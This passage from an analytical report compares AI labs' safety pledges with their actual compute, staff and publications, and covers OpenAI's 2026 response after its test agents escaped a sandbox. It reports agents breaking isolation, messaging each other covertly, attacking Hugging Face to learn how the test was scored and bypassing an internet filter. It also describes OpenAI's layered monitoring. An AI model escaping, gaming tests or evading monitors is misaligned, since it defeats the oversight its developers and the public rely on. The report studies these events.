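That summer five US senators, including Brian Schatz, asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage of its compute went to safety research. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July 2024 that the company was keeping its promise to allocate 20% of its compute to safety research over several years. Kwon added that OpenAI had always meant the commitment to cover safety efforts across the company, not just one team. He did not state how much compute OpenAI had allocated so far.

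Altman posted the next day that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* reproduced the post.

OpenAI can reasonably argue that the pledge didn't reserve the compute for a single team. It wrote in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute, and the longer wording of the pledge named the problem the compute was meant to solve but not the team that would get it.

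The original 2023 wording gives much less support to the broader purpose. OpenAI promised the compute for aligning superintelligence and described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. The 2024 phrase "safety efforts" could include filters that stop ChatGPT from helping with a crime, so OpenAI could have met much of the target with work it was already doing or would have needed to do anyway to sell its products.

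Altman's post also omits that the pledge covered only compute secured by July 2023. Anyone who read only his post would have thought that OpenAI was giving safety a fifth of all the compute it had in 2024, a far larger commitment. The letter included the limit, but only in the easily missed phrase "had secured".

Even under the company-wide reading, it's unclear who was using the compute. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, told Fortune (2024) in August that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence were still at OpenAI. That is one former employee's count, and it leaves out people working on the safety of current products. Rosie Campbell, who worked on another OpenAI team concerned with long-term risks, later testified that near the end of 2024 she learned the company was dissolving her team too (Piedmont Exedra).

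### What 20% could have amounted to

Giving safety "20% of the compute" could have meant a fifth of the chips in each of the four years. It could also have meant only as much work as those chips can do in one year, spread over four, either evenly at 5% a year or as 1–2% for three years with most of the total in the fourth. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team which it was.

An invented example shows how much these readings differ. Suppose OpenAI's capacity doubles every year, from 1 unit in the first year to 2, 4 and then 8, for a four-year total of 15. The table gives the percentage of each year's capacity that would go to safety.

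| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of each year's actual capacity | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% of first-year capacity, every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| 5% of first-year capacity, every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 2% of first-year capacity for three years, then 14% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 1.3% |

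Safety gets 0.2 units a year in the second row, or 0.8 of the 15 units over four years, and 0.05 units a year in the third, or 0.2 of the 15. If capacity instead grew fourfold every year, as Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, safety's share over the four years would be 0.9% in the second row and 0.2% in the third.

The word "secured" is also ambiguous, because AI companies sign contracts for chips long before they receive them. When the pledge was new, the South China Morning Post took it to cover the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include future deliveries. Suppose that by July 2023 OpenAI had contracted for the first doubling but no later growth. A fifth of the secured capacity would then be 0.2 units in the first year and 0.4 in each of the next three, or 9.3% of the four-year total. If its contracts had covered all the growth, the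 share would be the full 20% in the top row.

The New Yorker's figure of 1–2% is well below the first-year figure in the top three rows but fits the last row. Under the last row's interpretation, OpenAI could have given the team 2% and disbanded it after ten months without missing its target, because most of the compute wasn't due until the year ending in mid-2027. The team's treatment therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the literal terms of its pledge.

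Providing most of the compute late would have made some sense, since the team meant to build its automated researcher first and use vast amounts of compute afterwards. But if OpenAI had planned this, it apparently never told the researchers who were supposed to plan around it. Waiting would also give up the advantage that early safety work has in Gan's models.

Most people who read the announcement would have expected the team to get substantial compute from the start, and by that reading OpenAI broke the pledge.

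### Why the compute went elsewhere

OpenAI's leaders may have lost some of their conviction after the announcement. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's access to compute got worse after the fight over Altman's dismissal. They said that without Sutskever, the team had no member with enough influence in the company to win arguments about its allocation. If so, the team's compute had depended heavily on one executive's standing, and it could shrink even if no one else came to care less about safety.

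Another source told Kahn that the shortages began in the team's earliest days, well before the boardroom fight. That would suggest the people who allocated chips never regarded the pledge as binding. The two accounts can both be true if access was poor at first and then got worse.

Product demand mattered too. OpenAI's leaders knew that ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was popular when they made the pledge, but they may not have foreseen how much compute it would need. Fortune (2024) reported that by May 2024 new recruits often had backgrounds in products, sales and marketing, while earlier employees had come from AI research or safety.

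Campbell described the same shift when she testified in Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, another co-founder, accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich insiders. Under cross-examination, she agreed that building commercial products took computing power, but said this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Many at OpenAI would probably respond, as the questioning hinted, that a lab needs investors and customers to pay for its chips, including those its safety researchers use.

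Sutskever testified that the Superalignment team had been doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term", according to AI News' *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* (2026). Neither witness is reported to have said how much compute the team received. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury found for OpenAI and that Musk said he would appeal. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had kept its compute pledge.

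As in the one-developer formula, a low share alone can't show whether OpenAI's leaders cared too little or its products were worth too much. The refusals are more informative, because if the team really had only 1–2% of the compute, OpenAI could have doubled its allocation by giving it another 1–2%. Executives who valued this research anywhere near as much as the pledge implied would probably have done that, even with customers waiting.

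They may instead have doubted that this was the right research. When Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that safety work had to keep up with each new model. Kahn thought they favoured testing models already in development over theoretical work on making more powerful future models safe. Someone with that view could turn down the team's requests even while worrying a great deal about disasters.

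Altman told the New Yorker in 2026 that his "vibes" didn't really fit with much traditional AI safety work, as The Decoder reported. The remark came long after the events, but it is consistent with his never having fully shared the team's outlook. In September 2026, however, his company paused training of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost" according to OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, so the remark doesn't mean that he would always refuse to give up a competitive advantage for safety.

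The most likely explanation is that Sutskever and Leike meant the pledge seriously, but the executives who allocated chips treated it as an aspiration. Strong demand for products then made the pledge harder to honour. There is weaker evidence that any of them became less worried about superintelligence during those ten months.

### What a checkable pledge would have specified

A pledge that outsiders could check would need to state an amount as well as a percentage. OpenAI could have published how much computing power it had on 5 July 2023 and whether it was counting chips on order. The pledge also needed a schedule with a minimum for each quarter, because OpenAI set its budgets quarterly.

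The pledge would also have to define which work qualified and who controlled the compute. A hypothetical pledge might read: "Every quarter until July 2027, the head of alignment will control 4,000 of the 20,000 H100-equivalents we have today, for research on aligning systems smarter than people." Measuring in H100-equivalents, which adjust for the speed of each chip, would stop the company from meeting its target with a large number of old chips. The team would then have to ask for flex compute only after it had used up its own. If OpenAI disbanded the team, it would have to say who now controlled the 4,000 H100-equivalents.

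This version would still shrink to 2.5% of capacity by the fourth year if capacity doubled annually. OpenAI could have avoided that by promising a percentage of its current capacity each quarter, but the commitment would then have grown with the company, and executives might have hesitated to agree to it.

Someone outside the company would also have to see the records. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements that let four independent organisations study its models and safeguards from inside the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed this but found it weaker than the employee-level access that Altman had promised in September. The assessors' first task is to examine alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. OpenAI's list of materials for them includes model checkpoints, source code and training data, but not compute budgets. One of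 the four, Apollo Research, says OpenAI can ask it to remove details from its reports because they are confidential, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. An auditor with similar terms and access to the quarterly compute budgets could have established by the end of 2023 how much compute the Superalignment team was getting.

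## Stated concern and safety effort compared across labs

If leaders' convictions largely determine how much a lab devotes to safety, labs whose leaders worry more about AI should devote more to it. Labs disclose too little about their compute for outsiders to check this directly. People have instead counted papers, staff and job openings, or asked experts to grade what each lab does.

### Publications

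In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) compared three labs' publications with their reputations for safety work. People who work on AI safety generally think Anthropic puts the most effort into it, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and then Meta and xAI. Finke collected 86 posts from Anthropic's blog (2021–2025), 59 from OpenAI's (2016–2025) and 233 papers from DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. He used a language model to estimate, from the titles alone, the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve to each lab's safety share over time.

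Anthropic's safety share fell, OpenAI's rose, and DeepMind's seemed to rise slightly, which didn't match the labs' reputations. Finke plotted these shares without giving percentages in the text, and the labs' 90% confidence intervals overlap or almost overlap, so the data don't support a firm ranking. Finke still concluded that Anthropic's reputation rests mostly on its work from around 2023, and that someone judging only by current output might rank it equal to OpenAI.

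Part of Anthropic's decline may come from how Finke collected the posts. A reader commenting on Finke's post pointed out that Anthropic publishes much of its safety work on a separate alignment blog, and listed 15 examples that Finke had not counted. If half of the 86 counted posts were about safety, adding those 15 would raise Anthropic's safety share from 50% to 57%. Finke agreed to include them in a second version.

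A more basic objection was that labs keep most of their capability research secret. A lab with 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects might publish 8 safety papers and 9 capability papers. Safety would then make up 47% of its publications but only 10% of its projects. If the lab stopped publishing capability research, safety's share of its publications would rise to 100%, even if its projects stayed the same. The commenter who raised this added that DeepMind publishes a lot of research in the natural sciences, which lowers safety's share of its publications but has little to do with how it divides its work on language models.

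Finke asked whether filtering out the unrelated research would solve the problem, and expected labs to publish at least their successful results after about six months. The commenter replied that only non-public data would solve it, because frontier labs rarely share research that improves their best models. The commenter seems right about measuring how labs divide their resources. The count can still show what labs choose to make public, although safety researchers at DeepMind had told Finke that they found it harder to get resources or permission to publish.

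The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, avoids part of this problem by counting only safety papers. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists company research that could plausibly help avert large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks labs' safety practices, compiled the list up to July 2025, and the institute extended it to the end of May 2026.

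| Lab | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic published almost three times as many safety papers in 2025 as in 2023. This is compatible with the falling share in Finke's data, because Anthropic's other publications may have grown even faster.

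These totals don't account for the size of each lab. A crude correction is to divide the number of safety papers each lab published in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate of its computing capacity at the end of that year. This gives about 17 papers per million H100-equivalents at Anthropic, 6 at DeepMind, 5 at OpenAI, 1 at Meta and none at xAI. DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 4 to 9, given the uncertainty about its chips. Anthropic leads even at the top of that range, but the calculation doesn't measure how much compute each paper took.

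A paper count also depends on the compiler's judgement. *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*, probably an early version of the list in the index, includes its compiler's warning that the inclusion rules were unclear and somewhat inconsistent, and that it mostly left out collaborations with outside researchers. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used a broader definition in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* and got a much larger count, with 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI, or about 12%.

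A lab's choice of safety research topics may reveal more about its buy-in than the number of papers it publishes. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) identified three areas that companies had barely studied and would probably have little commercial reason to pursue. One was "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the misbehaviour. Anthropic has since published work of this kind and pays outside fellows to do more. Funding research with no obvious commercial payoff is better evidence of buy-in than publishing another paper on blocking harmful requests.

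Older papers can also make a company's current safety effort look larger than it is. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported in 2024 that Google and Microsoft were among the largest publishers of AI safety papers, according to a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Much of that research predated ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how Microsoft has divided its resources since the race to build products began. Microsoft isn't among the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index either.

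### Staff and job openings

Headcounts would measure safety effort more directly, but labs mostly don't give them. The Future of Life Institute asked companies for the approximate number of full-time technical staff on their safety research teams. Of the five companies that returned the survey, only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", and that was for a team working on immediate product safety. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, and Anthropic and Meta named teams, but none of the three gave headcounts. The published answers show nothing for DeepMind.

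Outside estimates of safety headcount are rough. In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that everyone working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, or a few hundred people. Estimates of the wider field are also rough. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* relies partly on its compiler's guesses about what fraction of staff at non-technical organisations work on AI safety.

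Job advertisements are public, so they are easier to count. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that in March research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. The share of sales and related roles had risen over the previous year from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. The paper did not report safety as a separate category, and the research roles presumably include capability work.

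Epoch AI's daily archive of job postings, described in its *Leading AI companies*, covers only Anthropic and OpenAI. A careful count of its safety roles could show trends at those two labs, but not how they compare with DeepMind, Meta or xAI. An anonymous website, *What frontier AI labs are actually building* (2026), counted 58 "trust and safety" openings at OpenAI in May, roughly 9% of the company's openings. That label often covers content moderation and fraud, so the figure is a poor measure of hiring for research on controlling powerful AI.

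Postings also reflect a lab's plans for growth rather than its current staff. One advertisement may lead to ten hires or none, and a lab that filled its safety teams years ago may advertise fewer roles than one starting from nothing. In *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours reported seeing fewer safety-relevant postings at OpenAI over the previous year and more at DeepMind. By July 2026 OpenAI was advertising for a researcher on biological and chemical risks at a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026). A lab that pays this much clearly wants the work done, but it may want it for commercial or legal reasons.

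Grants to outside researchers are one of the few kinds of safety spending with a known dollar amount. According to the index, DeepMind runs a fund that gives out $5–15 million a year, and OpenAI committed $7.5 million in February 2026 to a fund for independent alignment research. OpenAI's commitment is about 0.1% of its estimated spending on R&D compute in 2025. The institute found no grant programme at Meta or xAI.

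### The AI Safety Index

The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from testing for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Seven independent experts reviewed the evidence and graded the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. Scores run from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The "existential safety" area concerns controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

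| Lab | What its leaders have said about extreme risk | Overall | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei puts the chance of catastrophic outcomes at roughly 25% | C+ (2.66) | D+ |
| OpenAI | Altman spoke of "lights out for all of us" in 2023 but has sounded more optimistic since | C (2.28) | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis wants the risks taken as seriously as climate change | C (2.01) | D |
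| Meta | Zuckerberg long played down extreme risks, but newer leaders take them more seriously | D+ (1.32) | F |
| xAI | Musk put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10–20% in 2024 | F (0.65) | F |

The comparison is partly circular as evidence for the apparent pattern that concerned leaders run safer labs, to which xAI is the exception. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company's leaders talk publicly about catastrophic risk, and another is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. A lab can therefore improve its score by talking more, without moving any chips or engineers to safety work.

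The institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell a secretive lab from a careless one, can't verify what companies claim, and may undervalue safety culture because it is hard to document. The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect later decisions such as OpenAI's two-week pause in some training in August, which PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* describes. The biggest gap for comparing safety shares is that no indicator measures the fraction of compute or staff a lab gives to safety.

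### Google DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, has warned for years that AI could be terribly destructive and has called deception by AI systems "incredibly dangerous". He and two other senior figures at DeepMind signed a public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. He has also said he would support a pause in frontier development, though the Future of Life Institute notes that all such offers from lab leaders depend on rivals in several countries stopping too.

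However, Hassabis works under Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who told a 2025 summit in Paris that the biggest risk could be missing out. DeepMind has to share Google's chips with the rest of the company, so Hassabis probably can't set its safety budget based only on his own convictions. The reviewers found it unclear which body at the company could halt a release independently of its executives.

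DeepMind has a strong research record, with 40 safety papers on the institute's list. In April 2025 its safety team also published a detailed plan for guarding against misaligned AI. Developers would first try to train the model to behave well, then use monitoring and security to limit the damage if that failed. The plan shows that DeepMind employs people who take the problem seriously, but it does not show how much compute they get.

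DeepMind has gradually dropped its promise to pause for safety reasons. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how it will respond to dangerous capabilities, the company said it "would put on hold" deployment or development if its safeguards weren't ready. In the second version, it said its response "may involve" a halt, and in the third it removed the commitment. An update in April 2026 expanded the section on misalignment but did not restore the commitment.

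### Meta

Of the labs compared here, Meta comes closest to a before-and-after test of leadership. Mark Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, were for years the best-known sceptics of extreme risk at a major lab. In 2024 Zuckerberg described deceptive AI as one of the "longer-term theoretical risks" and said Meta focused more on the risks it could already see. But he did worry that an untrustworthy government or company would get a very powerful AI before anyone else.

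In 2025 Meta reorganised its AI work under Alexandr Wang, who had co-written a paper warning that superintelligence could help rogue actors engineer bioweapons and attack critical infrastructure. LeCun left in November. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta has since put more emphasis on catastrophic risk. It published three safety papers in the first five months of 2026, up from one in all of 2025, and its survey response listed teams for preparedness, alignment and security. It also gave outside evaluators access to its model Muse Spark before release. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the index.

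Three papers are a small sample, and the rest of the change is hard to interpret. Meta's new framework, published in April 2026, covers loss of control for the first time. But it no longer requires Meta to stop developing a model that crosses the most dangerous threshold; the prescribed response is now "develop with mitigations". For the threshold below that, the response changed from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations".

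When its leadership changed, Meta was also trying to catch up with the frontier and had become more cautious about releasing its models openly. Deadlines under American and European rules were approaching, and several companies updated their frameworks around the same time. Meta might well have published a similar document even if sceptics had still been running it. The new leaders probably made Meta more willing to discuss extreme risk and test for it, but there is little evidence that they moved a larger share of resources to safety.

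### xAI

The gap between what the founder says and what the company does is widest at xAI, which became SpaceXAI. Elon Musk called AI humanity's biggest existential threat in 2014, and in 2026 he told the jury in Musk v. Altman that it "could kill us all". The 2026 warning also served his case against a competitor, but he had been saying similar things for more than a decade, since before he had an AI company of his own to promote.

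The Future of Life Institute counted no safety papers from xAI and found no programme to fund or mentor outside safety researchers. Its reviewers saw "no evidence of a meaningful safety team". This doesn't prove that no such team exists, because xAI didn't answer the 2026 survey and may do safety work that it never publishes. But a substantial team would normally leave some public trace, such as a paper.

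xAI does have a risk framework, dated August 2025, with numerical thresholds for a few dangers and a commitment to shut a system down fully in an emergency. The reviewers considered the thresholds effectively non-binding because the framework doesn't establish who would decide that a model had crossed one or what would happen to its release. They also found no tests of whether xAI's models could automate AI research. In the index's section on present-day harm, the company failed partly because of reports that people had used its model Grok to generate sexual images of minors.

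xAI has also moved away from any formal duty to the public. It became a benefit corporation in April 2023, with a stated purpose of having a positive impact on society and the environment, but gave up that status in May 2024. SpaceX, another Musk company, bought xAI in February 2026.

Musk may sincerely fear AI and still devote few resources to safety if he believes the best protection is for his own company to win. Another possible explanation is that xAI had the least computing power of the five large labs at the end of 2025, and in models of an AI race, a team that is behind gains most from cutting corners. In either case, his warnings would be a poor predictor of how much xAI spends on safety. A third possibility is that he doesn't give the danger much weight when he runs the company, whatever he says in public.

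### Why five labs can't isolate buy-in

Whether stated concern tracks safety effort across labs depends heavily on xAI. A debatable ranking of the labs by how alarmed their leaders sound, from most to least, is Anthropic, xAI, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. Without xAI, this order exactly matches the order by number of safety papers. Including xAI lowers the rank correlation from 1, a perfect match, to 0.4. A random ordering would do at least that well about a quarter of the time.

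The smaller companies add little evidence on whether stated concern goes with safety effort. The chief executive of Z.ai signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely, yet the institute found no safety papers from his company. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral, has often dismissed warnings about extreme risk as a distraction, and Mistral came last in the index. Mistral's result is consistent with a link between concern and effort, but Z.ai's is not, and both companies have far fewer resources than the American leaders.

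Even a strong correlation between leaders' stated concern and a lab's safety effort would be hard to interpret, because labs with concerned leaders tend to have other advantages. Anthropic's founders set it up as a safety research lab, which attracted researchers who wanted to do that work. It also has plenty of money and some of the most capable models. A lab with such models has more dangerous behaviour to study, and more customers and officials asking about it. There are too few labs to separate the effect of leaders' concern from the effects of these other factors.

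Anthropic and Meta are both American companies subject to much the same laws, and Epoch AI estimates that they have fairly similar computing capacity. In 2025, Anthropic published 20 safety papers and Meta published one. Differences in regulation or computing capacity can't explain a gap that large. Buy-in among leaders and researchers is a natural explanation, although Meta was also further from the frontier, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in its reputation for safety.

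But the labs look much more alike when safety would mean falling behind competitors. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Some of them now make their safeguards depend partly on what competitors do. Publishing twenty papers a year is a much smaller sacrifice for a frontier lab than stopping a major training run while its rivals continue. A difference in buy-in could therefore have a large effect on how much safety research labs publish and a much smaller one on whether they slow down alone.

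## OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face, 2026

Comparing OpenAI with itself over time avoids many of the differences that make five labs hard to compare. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki were running the company both early in 2026, when it was concentrating its resources on ChatGPT, and in August, when it stopped some of its most important training and moved compute and engineers to safety.

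*OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes the company's earlier priorities. Ten current and former employees said OpenAI was taking resources from experimental work to improve the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers had to apply to top executives for computing "credits", and those who didn't work on language models often got none, or too few to test their ideas. Chen, the chief research officer, replied that long-term foundational research still took most of OpenAI's compute. That category isn't the same as safety research and probably includes plenty of capability work.

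So a few executives could redirect compute at short notice. They used that power to refuse the Superalignment team's requests after the 2023 pledge, and to shift compute toward safety in August 2026.

### The intrusion and what alarmed OpenAI's leaders

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should have kept them away from other people's systems. The AI agents escaped and, between 11 and 13 July, attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and code. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

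OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, alongside reports by METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board they had no permission to use. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

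The attack became more alarming on 7 August, when OpenAI concluded from internal tests that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached "Critical". This is the highest level of cyber risk in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* that Astra played no part in the breach.

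Altman also told the journalist Alex Heath, in an exchange quoted by Mowshowitz, that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Mowshowitz thinks this misalignment was perhaps the main reason OpenAI reacted so forcefully. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had shown how urgent they were. The intrusion was therefore one of at least three causes within about a month, and outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI would have changed without it.

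### What OpenAI paused and moved

OpenAI described most of the August measures in its post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Brockman gave the figure for engineers, and Chen gave MIT Technology Review the figure for compute. The account of the September events comes from OpenAI's statements, as reported by the Press Trust of India, and from a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters.

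| When | What OpenAI did | Stated size or length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, straight after the intrusion | Paused frontier models in its research clusters on runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Not stated | OpenAI |
| By 18 August | Paused RL training on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | OpenAI |
| August | Kept its largest planned frontier RL run on hold | Still on hold on 18 August, with no end date given | OpenAI |
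| August | Extended its monitoring of models during training and testing | Roughly 20% of the inference compute monitored | OpenAI |
| After the intrusion | Moved production engineers to security | A quarter of them | Brockman |
| After the intrusion | Moved compute from training to safety | 5–10% | Chen |
| By 25 September | Paused all other training, testing and inference with tools for its most capable models | Until it has further safeguards | Press Trust of India |
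| Late September | Shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | One model | Reuters |

Soon after the July pause began, OpenAI restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed its research jobs one by one to decide which could resume. In mid-August, many Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment jobs first, which is one of the few concrete signs that safety researchers had gained priority over their colleagues.

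The August pause affected reinforcement learning, in which a model can learn to cheat by scoring well without doing the task. OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen its training environments, test them by attacking them, and extend its monitoring.

The new monitoring works in stages. Small detectors read the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. If they flag something, the system escalates it to increasingly expensive AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and any visible reasoning. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

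Before August, OpenAI monitored its internal use of frontier models and its frontier RL runs, but not every run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all RL training and tests with tools if the model is at least as capable as Sol, the model before Astra. For Astra, it extended the requirement to any inference with tools.

These measures did not prevent another failure. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The monitoring system was supposed to shut the model down automatically but only alerted staff, according to Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*. OpenAI stopped that run and then announced the much broader September pause. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to OpenAI's agents probing US government websites over the summer.

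OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving it a few weeks before its planned release probably lost OpenAI more business than any single step it took in August. But a model that exceeds its permissions is also a poor product, and customers might have rejected it or sued.

### What the percentages measure

The 20%, the 5–10% and the quarter each measure something different. The 20% for monitoring applies only to the inference compute that OpenAI monitors. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute for R&D and uses 30 of them for monitored inference. Monitoring would take another 6 units, or 6% of R&D compute. If serving customers took as much compute as R&D, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025, those 6 units would be 3% of the company's total compute.

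Chen's 5–10% is harder to interpret because it could be a share of all OpenAI's compute, of its R&D compute, or only of the compute it had been using for training. If it referred to training, and training took 60 of the 100 R&D units in the example, the transfer would be 3 to 6 units. Monitoring alone could use all of that. Adding the 20% to Chen's figure might therefore count some of the same chips twice, besides mixing percentages of different totals.

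Chen's figure is also a change, and OpenAI has not published the share of compute that safety had before it. Moving 5–10% of the company's total compute to safety would bring safety's share to 7–12% if it had started at 2%, or to 15–20% if it had started at 10%.

Brockman's figure of a quarter applies only to production engineers, who usually keep a company's live systems running. That experience can help them build secure sandboxes, but they may know little about alignment research. The figure doesn't show how many people moved or for how long.

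A pause doesn't in itself transfer resources to safety, since the chips can do other capability work in the meantime. There is some evidence that they did. Fortune (2026) reported in September that experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record in mid-August, in company data going back to January 2025. By then the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI agents' work a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*).

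These figures make it unlikely that research slowed across the company, but they count experiments without measuring their size or purpose. OpenAI said it was running smaller training jobs and tests while the largest run was on hold, and many small safety experiments would raise the count just as capability experiments would.

OpenAI said the security work came at "great cost" but gave no figure. Experts told Fortune that investigating the intrusion had probably used $4–15 million of compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $8 billion on R&D compute in 2025, or $22 million a day. By these estimates, the investigation cost less than an average day of R&D compute in 2025. The delays to training probably cost far more. METR and Redwood investigated the intrusion, but no outside organisation has published a check of the figures for monitoring, engineers or compute.

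### Pachocki's case for limiting scaling

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), made the most detailed argument for giving safety this kind of priority in *An Alien Mind*. The argument starts from how developers make AI. They repeat a simple optimisation step with an enormous amount of compute and get a system whose overall behaviour they can't fully explain. Alignment then depends on generalisation, because the model has to apply the values it learned in training to situations that training never covered.

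Pachocki saw weaknesses in both of the main ways to teach those values. One is to reward behaviour that fits a written set of principles, usually with another AI as the judge. This works well on average but can fail in unfamiliar situations. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that violated the spirit of their training. The other relies on good examples in the pre-training data. Later training on very hard goals can undermine it, because the model may learn to use its good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

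No theory predicts how well either method will generalise, so Pachocki thinks checking the result is arguably even more important than the methods. OpenAI has mainly done this by monitoring the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise this reasoning directly, so that training doesn't directly encourage the model to hide bad intentions in it.

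But its tests indicate that the method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, which developers do have to supervise. They have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it out. Pachocki therefore expects progress in AI to depend increasingly on how far developers can trust their monitoring, and concludes that scaling "has to be constrained by our confidence in safety". He believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

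He thought the strongest reason to keep training quickly was that people will need much smarter AI to defend against other AI, for instance by securing important computer systems before attackers reach them, but he did not accept this as an excuse for recklessness. He also noted that past advances in alignment and monitoring were closely tied to general progress in AI. If that continues, a lab that moves all its resources from capability to safety could slow some of its safety research too.

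His essay also shows how competition limits what a worried scientist will do alone. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves AI because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He said OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but he also wanted safety requirements that bind the whole industry. Abdullahi (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* that the essay announced no immediate slowdown. OpenAI had released Astra three days before the essay, and the broad September pause began within three weeks after it.

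Pachocki later told Time that safety now constrains OpenAI's development as much as compute does. If he is right, even a manager who cares only about capability has a reason to fund safety work, because it gets the lab to its next model sooner when the next big run can't start until the lab trusts its safeguards. But a lab that sets this requirement for itself can also relax it. Whether it keeps the requirement when a rival is about to overtake it would therefore be better evidence of its buy-in than its safety budget.

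### Robinson's criticism and OpenAI's reply

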